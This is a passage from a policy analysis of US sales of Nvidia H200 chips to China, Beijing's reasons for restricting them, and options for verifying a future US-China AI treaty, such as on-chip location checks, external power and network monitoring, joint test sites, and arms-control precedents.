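Beijing's distinction between training and inference is the most revealing evidence. The AZB cites a report that officials would let companies buy H200s for training but wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model). A model's weights have to be on the chips for both, so a backdoor could expose them either way, but the Chinese alternatives are weaker for training than for inference. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) likewise cites analysts who thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

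The rule about keeping chips outside the mainland also fits industrial policy better than it fits security concerns. If Nvidia could disable a chip remotely, it could do so as easily in Malaysia as in Shanghai, and American officials could inspect the chip much more easily in Malaysia. Keeping the chips abroad gives their owners little protection from Washington, but it leaves more of the Chinese market to domestic makers.

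If the Chinese government believed that Nvidia hid controls in its products, it would have good reason to stop purchases of the weaker ones too, but Chinese customers have ordered them in large numbers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, from Tom's Hardware, reports orders for more than 6 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with American export rules. That is at least twice as many as Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. Chinese customers also bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards in 2026.

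The industrial explanation can account for these orders, even though the cards compete with Chinese inference chips, because Chinese makers can't meet demand. Tom's Hardware puts their 2026 supply at up to 3.5 million chips, including about a million made overseas, against demand well above 5 million. These figures count weak and strong chips alike, but a shortfall of at least 1.5 million would explain why a government committed to self-sufficiency still tolerates a lot of foreign hardware.

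Some evidence suggests that Beijing was bargaining. The summons came two days after a round of trade talks in Stockholm, and a little over four months later Trump offered China the H200, which is several times faster than the H20 it had refused. Beijing may not have planned this outcome, and it kept limiting imports after the offer, so it can't have been holding out only for the H200.

Minerals are a much clearer bargaining tool. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in response to wider American chip controls, and suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension until January, despite new American curbs on rented compute. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* quotes Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, who told Bloomberg that Beijing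 "retains a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further".

Industrial policy therefore best explains the pattern of restrictions. The security fears may well be sincere, but they do not explain why Beijing allows some Nvidia chips and not others. Bargaining may explain some of the timing.

The best test would be to offer China two equally powerful chips, one with location checks and one without, and see whether Beijing allowed in only the one without. Nobody has done this. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act and Nvidia resumes shipments, H200s sold before and after the location-check requirement takes effect would come close to such a pair. If Beijing banned only the later ones, that would be strong evidence that it objected to the checks themselves.

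If industrial policy is the main cause, China's reluctance to buy H200s is weak evidence of whether it would accept verification in a treaty. Milder checks would also not increase sales much, and advocates of verified sales would struggle to sell enough chips in China on any terms.

### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments discussed AI while these limits were in force. On 20 September 2026, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. They discussed AI as part of their trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry, MOFCOM, called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. American and Chinese officials had already discussed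 AI outside that mechanism, in Geneva in May 2024.

MOFCOM also schedules American end-use checks in China, so the officials who would have to approve visits to Chinese data centres may already be in contact with those who discuss AI risks. Neither government has published anything that suggests they have connected the two subjects.

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington a few days later, from 23 to 25 September. The two presidents agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI-related incidents, with the next round of talks in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House published much the same terms, but called the technology "super intelligence". In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each government would have to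 tell the other.

In September, Bessent suggested that the talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

In a speech on 10 November, he said more specifically that the two sides expected to set up the incident channel and to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, mentions no plan to discuss chip sales or how to verify an agreement.

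A dispute over chips nearly overshadowed the next summit. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law outside American territory. He also said it broke understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

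Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

Trump flew to Shenzhen anyway on 18 November and met Xi for about an hour the next day. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The official Chinese summary did not address American chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The same article reports that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" the incident channel, and that its scope and operation were still unclear.

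On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the commitment. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Verified chips would not help much with monitoring, because a chip cannot show whether an officer approved an attack.

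In public, both governments have treated AI safety and chip controls as separate matters, and neither has listed verification on the agenda. Chips may still have come up in private, since the AI exchange in September was part of trade talks, where they would be a natural subject.

### Did the sales help the talks?

The dates give little support to the idea that the sales made Beijing more willing to negotiate. Beijing was still keeping most of the H200s out when it agreed to the dialogue in September, and the talks continued after the sales ended. By the time the presidents met in Shenzhen, Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips and Washington had moved against rented compute.

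The two countries had also reached a similar agreement without such sales. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the time, American rules barred exports of the H200 to China, and about two weeks later Washington widened its chip controls again. So a statement about human control doesn't seem to depend on whether China can buy American chips.

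Sales might have helped less directly, by persuading Beijing that Trump was not trying to hold China back at every opportunity. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks Trump's support for Huang's return to Nvidia reassured Chinese leaders that the president "believes in tech exports to China". Zhao disputes that China extended its mineral suspension to reward Huang's return. He says Beijing was preserving the truce and trying to stop the AI dispute from spreading.

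Even if Wilder is right, Trump's general attitude to exports is what reassured Beijing. Verification conditions played no part and might have weakened the effect.

The threat of further controls may have given Beijing a stronger motive to negotiate. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China urgently needs to stop the spiral of new export restrictions, and that good relations with Trump are its best way to do so.

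The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented foreign data centres and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. American action against both routes puts close to 40 percent of the expected total at risk. Compared with that, a few tens of thousands of H200s give Beijing only a small reason to negotiate. But the same figures could support selling more, because a country with more legal access to American chips would have more to lose if talks broke down.

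None of this shows how China would respond to a demand for inspections. So far the two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other of incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions. These commitments require little of either country, and none involves opening a data centre to inspectors. Beijing could therefore sincerely want AI talks and still reject a treaty with intrusive checks.

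Zhu Feng of Nanjing University cautioned after the Shenzhen meeting that summits would not change the underlying rivalry. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University defined success as turning the leaders' agreements into working arrangements, with institutions strong enough that the presidents need not settle every dispute. An incident channel with named officials and agreed rules on what to report would be a start, and better evidence of willingness to cooperate than another joint statement.

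### Would Beijing treat a treaty's checks differently?

Chinese officials have said almost nothing in public about how to verify an AI agreement. In September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone. He wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, and described relations with the United States in terms of "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Reciprocity would presumably mean inspecting American data centres too, though Guo did not say so.

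Chinese writing about export monitoring is far more specific, and mostly hostile. The Fudan University analysis that objects to "one-way transparency" also discusses the location checks in the Chip Security Act. It warns that servers at research institutions even in Europe or Asia could fall within "the traceable reach of the U.S. regulatory system". It cites the United Arab Emirates, which removed Huawei equipment as one of the conditions for receiving American chips. The analysis also suggests that controlled sales could keep foreign chipmakers in a "long-term follower position" more efficiently than a complete ban.

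This analysis describes location checks, sales caps and the removal of Huawei equipment as parts of an American plan to control the world's computing power. It doesn't address whether checks under a treaty would be different. A Chinese official who knew about verification only from accounts like this one would have good reason to associate it with containment.

Some Chinese scientists discuss verification apart from exports. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, signed a statement at a meeting of Chinese and Western researchers in Venice in September 2024. The statement called for research into techniques that would let governments verify safety claims made by AI developers, and possibly by other governments. The idea therefore has prominent supporters in China, though the signatories did not speak for Beijing.

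China has also accepted foreign inspectors when the rules applied to everyone. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and the treaty's inspectors visit chemical plants in China as they do in the United States. This suggests that Beijing cares more about who inspects, and on what terms, than about whether there are inspections at all. The example is only a rough guide to AI, because a data centre may hold military secrets and a company's most valuable models.

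Supporters of selling verified chips can hope that familiarity will make such inspections easier to accept. If engineers at Alibaba ran location checks for several years without trouble, they could tell their government that the checks had revealed little and disabled nothing. A later treaty would then require something Chinese officials already understood. The end-use checks that resumed in 2022 suggest that such visits can become routine, at least when refusing them has serious consequences.

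Conditional selling could also make Beijing less willing to negotiate, which is the gatekeeping objection. Chinese officials who first encounter verification as an American condition of sale may still see it as a tool of containment when it appears in a draft treaty.

So far there is more evidence for the second outcome. The internet regulator cited American tracking proposals when it summoned Nvidia, whereas nobody is known to have run the checks on H200s in China that might have made such checks familiar. One episode is weak evidence, particularly if the regulator mainly wanted a reason to favour domestic chips. But the accusation could still influence what other officials believe, even if it was insincere.

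Data centres in Southeast Asia offer slight evidence that conditional selling could make Beijing more willing to negotiate. Nvidia now requires providers there to run its Fleet Intelligence software to become official cloud partners, according to Tom's Hardware, and Chinese companies have been the region's biggest customers. If they keep renting from these providers, they will have shown that they can tolerate tracked chips when the alternative is too little compute. But they would learn little about verification, because the operator runs the software. The November rule on remote access may also push many of them out before they get used to tracked chips.

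Chinese companies may tolerate more monitoring than their government does. Alibaba might accept a location check to get 75,000 H200s, but officials in Beijing have to consider what Washington could do with the locations of all of China's chips. A check that reported only to the US Commerce Department would closely match what China's regulator alleged in 2025.

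## Could the same groundwork be laid without selling chips?

To practise verification in China, inspectors need AI chips there and owners who agree to the checks. By Epoch AI's count, China already has more than a million advanced chips, so a sale mainly adds a buyer who has to accept conditions. If the two governments could cooperate in some other way, the United States could prepare for a treaty without strengthening Chinese AI.

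### Adding checks to chips already installed

The CAIS Action Fund says that checking a chip's location by signal timing needs only a software update, but this is true only if the chip can prove its identity. Nvidia first put a root of trust on the chip itself in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20. The older Ampere chips, such as the A100s that Chinese companies bought before the 2022 controls, do not have one. An update could make an Ampere chip answer a signal, but another machine could easily answer in its place.

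Engineers have a prototype of the check for the H100, but Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence software, which supports Hopper chips such as the H100, offers attestation only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The chips themselves are probably not the obstacle, because Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* explains how to run remote attestation on Hopper servers with a separate tool. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* quotes an Nvidia official as saying the company was examining options for Hopper and Ampere.

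Huawei's chips are harder to assess. In *Ascend-CC*, researchers from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and the university ETH Zurich added attestation to an Ascend 910A by changing its firmware, with no new hardware. The change slowed the two models they give figures for by less than 1 percent. They did not test a location check or any later Ascend chip.

| Chips | Can the chip prove its identity? | Could an update add a location check? |
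|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere (A100) | Not with an on-chip root of trust | Only a weak one |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200, H20) | Yes | Yes, as the H100 prototype suggests |
| Nvidia Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |
| Huawei Ascend 910A | Yes, in a research prototype | Probably |
| Later Huawei Ascend chips | Unknown | Unknown |

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the Chip Security Act's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

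Even if Nvidia can add the check, a state might be able to defeat it. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an owner with laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might extract a chip's key and give it to a decoy. They propose instead to identify chips by small differences from manufacturing. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish serves as a fingerprint. A new random number changes the race each time, so the owner cannot replay an old answer. In 480 runs on 24 H200s, the method identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from a single run, and every time from the better of two runs.

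The method would be awkward to use on chips already in China. Tee and Happel would record each chip's fingerprints before its sale. To do this for an installed chip, inspectors would have to visit the site or trust the owner to run the program on the right machine. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who ran it 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip 2,900 kilometres further away and still reply on time.

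Checks on what a chip computes are a bigger problem for existing hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that on-chip checks will probably have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture, unless governments make a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. By the paper's calculation, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing 50,000 H200s would cost $1.5 billion, so selling insecure chips now could make a strict treaty more expensive later.

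There may be cheaper ways to improve old chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the flexHEG study, suggests putting seals and cameras around installed chips to reveal tampering. It also recommends finding out whether a firmware update could turn a processor already in the server into a secure monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, estimates that engineers could design and test one kind of flexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips.

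All this weakens the case for early sales. If updates and add-on devices are good enough for a treaty, inspectors can use the chips China already has. If they aren't, the H200s Washington licensed in 2026 won't be good enough either.

A seller does have one advantage, because it can require the check in the sales contract. The owner of a chip that is already installed has to volunteer, and Beijing would probably object to any update from Nvidia because China's regulator suspects backdoors. Nvidia describes its monitoring service as optional and publishes the code that customers install. But it also says this code sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, which is hard to reconcile with TechCrunch's report that the software sends nothing directly to Nvidia.

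Chinese officials may also worry about stricter laws later. Foster plans to propose one in 2027 requiring each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

Beijing would accept an update from Huawei for its own chips much more easily. Huawei also has a commercial reason to offer attestation, since the Zurich researchers designed theirs to protect customers' models from the cloud company running the machines. But they didn't try to defend against attacks that extract secrets by measuring side effects such as a chip's power use, so American inspectors would need much stronger evidence than the prototype provides.

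### Trying the checks at home first

American companies could test verification on their own chips without Beijing's cooperation. Alphabet may already have the beginnings of such a test. Two sources told Reuters that the company tracks the location of its Tensor AI chips in all its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

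A large trial would measure error rates that matter in practice. Tee and Happel got a perfect score with paired runs, but their test was so small that the true error rate could be as high as 1.5 percent. At a site with 10,000 H200s, that rate would mean 150 wrong identifications in every round. Inspectors could measure the true rate just as well in the United States as in China.

Friendly owners would not try to cheat, so governments would have to pay people to try. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and organised attempts to defeat the checks. Hardware security academics told them that chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products, although researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's security features in 2024 alone. A trial would take some engineers' time and reveal some embarrassing flaws, but it is better to find them before two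 governments rely on the checks.

An ally could act as the foreign inspector. If British officials checked an American data centre and Americans checked a British one, they would have to work out how to protect secrets and share results across a border. The reactors the United States offered to the IAEA in 1962 served a similar purpose.

China would not have to agree to any of this, though it might want to observe. Letting Chinese scientists observe checks at an American site would be a good answer to the complaint about "one-way transparency". But a trial among allies would not give Chinese engineers any experience or show whether Beijing would ever admit inspectors.

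### Open designs that Chinese companies could build

Chinese officials would more easily trust security circuits that Chinese engineers could inspect and build themselves. Huawei could build one of the published root-of-trust designs, OpenTitan or Caliptra, into an Ascend chip and use its own keys. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra for data-centre chips. OpenTitan uses RISC-V, an open processor standard that many Chinese companies have adopted to avoid depending on foreign licences.

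Aarne and Petrie add a third example, seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers have mathematically proved that its code matches its specification. They say such projects have few resources and that governments and philanthropists could easily provide more. Baker and colleagues also want AI chips to have circuits with open designs that are used only for security. Nvidia's chips instead rely on a processor that also handles other tasks, which makes it harder to secure.

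The main drawback is the time it would take. An open root of trust has to go into new silicon, so it would reach data centres only as owners replaced their chips. Commercial chipmakers may also resist adding one if it makes a product slower or delays its release.

A published design does not prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors would need to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the published code, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that no single technique gives enough protection. It proposes having neutral authorities check production and finding ways to share factory data without exposing trade secrets. Chinese chipmakers would still be reluctant to take part, because data on their equipment and suppliers would help Washington tighten its export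 controls.

Each country could also design the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, as Aarne and Petrie propose. Each side would then have a strong reason to make the enclosures hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not do this for the security processor, because a deliberate flaw in it might let the country that designed it restrict the other's computing.

Beijing could accept open designs without accepting inspections, since better security also protects Chinese companies from hackers. This makes open designs the easiest of the alternatives to start. For the same reason, adopting them would be weak evidence that China is willing to join a treaty.

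### Monitoring from outside the chip

Inspectors could avoid relying on untrusted chips by monitoring them from the outside. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which would copy a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and sensors, which would record the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would then check both against the declared work. A hidden job might make a declared one seem unusually slow, or make the chips use more power than the declared work requires.

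Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts, but its declared jobs should need only 8. If power use is proportional to the number of busy chips, about 2,000 chips are doing undeclared work. They could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about six days. An error of 2 percent in the estimate could hide 200 chips, which would take about 58 days to reach the limit. Power readings can therefore reveal large violations, but inspectors would also need other evidence to find small ones.

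These devices would work on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and engineers could add some of them to existing data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten also hope that outside monitoring can cover chips without built-in security, but are unsure whether it covers every case. Nobody has yet built suitable network taps or shown that the analysis works against someone determined to cheat. The strongest versions would also need new hardware next to the chips.

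The owner would worry that the monitoring devices were being used to spy. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use one simple published design, keep the devices off the internet, and take apart a random sample of them. China's representatives could accompany inspectors throughout a visit, as host governments have done for decades in nuclear arms control.

Beijing might accept a power meter long before it accepted a network tap, because the meter reveals much less. Neither device would depend on Nvidia's keys or firmware, which removes one of China's main objections. But both still require foreign inspectors to enter Chinese data centres, and China's commerce ministry could refuse this with or without chip sales.

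### A joint test site

A small shared data centre would let Chinese and American engineers try all these methods without opening one that is already in use. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" that two rivals could secure together. The inspecting country would supply, guard and operate the computers in an inner room. The country being inspected would control the outer room, search people as they left, and block radio signals and cable connections. The inspectors could then rerun part of the declared training without being able to take the model away.

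Scher and Thiergart list mutually trusted data centres among the things that governments need to start early. Equipping one with 128 H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $4 million, not counting the building and staff. That would be enough for one government's engineers to hide a training run among ordinary jobs while engineers from the other government tried to find it. The two teams could then swap roles and publish how often each method failed.

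A site of that size in a neutral country would add almost nothing to China's compute. If the chips were H200s, they would total about 2 million TPP, one sixth of the 12 million at which BIS's November rule on remote access begins to apply. Other American rules on sharing controlled technology could still hinder the project.

Equal status would appeal to China. Its engineers would help choose the tests, inspect as well as be inspected, and see exactly what an American check could reveal. The risk is that either country could also learn how to beat the checks, or use the site to spy.

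### Did technical work without a sale lead to treaties?

Seismologists spent almost 20 years testing parts of a monitoring system for a nuclear test ban before governments finished negotiating the ban. In 1976, a disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which would study how countries could share seismic data to detect nuclear explosions. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries, and none had to buy anything to take part.

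In 1984, in the group's first big trial, 37 countries exchanged brief measurements from about 75 stations. The second trial, in 1991, added recordings of the ground's movement. In the third, which began in January 1995 while governments were negotiating the treaty, stations sent data continuously to a prototype centre near Washington.

Governments reused much of this. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in September 1996, provides for a network of 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, based on the design from the third trial. The prototype centre's software and methods went to the treaty's permanent data centre in Vienna. The treaty has not come into force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. Its network nevertheless detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

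This is better evidence for joint testing than anything in the history of chip sales. The analogy is incomplete, because a seismometer in Norway can detect an explosion in Russia, while computing produces no comparable signal that can be detected from another country. The trials also did not make governments want a treaty. Formal negotiations began only in 1994, after the Cold War ended.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was much quicker and more intrusive. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the Americans doubted that they could verify it and had not ratified it. For the experiment, each government let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its test site, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

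At each site, the scientists compared two ways of measuring the explosion. The Americans preferred to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviets preferred seismic readings from further away. A new protocol to the treaty, signed in June 1990, allowed both methods, and the treaty came into force that December.

In an AI version, American and Chinese engineers could each monitor one training run in the other's country, using power sensors and reports from the chips themselves. The 1988 experiment suggests that two rivals can arrange this within months when their leaders want it. But the leaders in 1988 already had a signed treaty with a definite limit. The United States and China have agreed only to talk about AI, so their engineers would not yet know which limit to test.

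The closest precedent involving China ended badly. In the mid-1990s, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began exchanges with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They worked on how to guard and account for nuclear material, among other subjects, and jointly demonstrated equipment for doing so in Beijing in 1998.

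In May 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, accused China of stealing American nuclear weapon designs, and the exchanges stopped. Some of the work on guarding nuclear material later resumed through other Chinese and American agencies, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre in Beijing. Knowledge and contacts from the 1990s may have helped, but the centre opened 17 years after the exchanges ended.

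A joint AI test site would face the same accusation of spying, probably sooner, because model weights are easy to copy and very valuable to private companies. But chip sales are no safer from politics. Nvidia stopped shipping the H200s in November 2026, less than a year after Trump approved their sale.

### Are chips a better inducement?

Supporters of sales can reply that Beijing has little reason to join a research project or a seminar on power meters, whereas Chinese companies badly want chips, as the tripled price of H200 servers showed. The validated end-user programme also suggests that easier supply can help secure an agreement on inspections.

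China's restrictions on buying H200s weaken this reply. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but the government kept most of them out, and only the government can admit inspectors. It will not accept inspections that it considers a threat to national security in exchange for chips that it mostly keeps out. Blackwell chips might be more tempting, but selling those would reduce the United States' lead much more, and the AI Overwatch Act would be an obstacle.

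Joint work also offers Beijing a view of the much larger American AI programme, which no chip sale does. Letting Chinese engineers monitor one American training run could be worth more to Beijing than several thousand H200s, though it would also be harder to get through Congress than a chip sale.

Even if chips are a strong incentive, a government that sells them before a treaty has less to offer during the negotiations. The draft treaty article on the If Anyone Builds It website would allow sales of AI chips to members but not to outsiders. Its commentary describes access to monitored chips as "a positive incentive to join the treaty". This reasoning supports selling chips to China as part of a deal, once the parties have settled the checks and the members' obligations.

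Waiting also has a drawback, because an offer of American chips becomes less valuable as Huawei's chips improve. Beijing might also doubt a promise of future sales, since Washington has changed its terms of supply before. The two governments could reduce both problems by exchanging small steps, such as one shipment of chips for one joint monitoring trial. If Beijing took the chips but refused the trial, Washington would find out after only one shipment.
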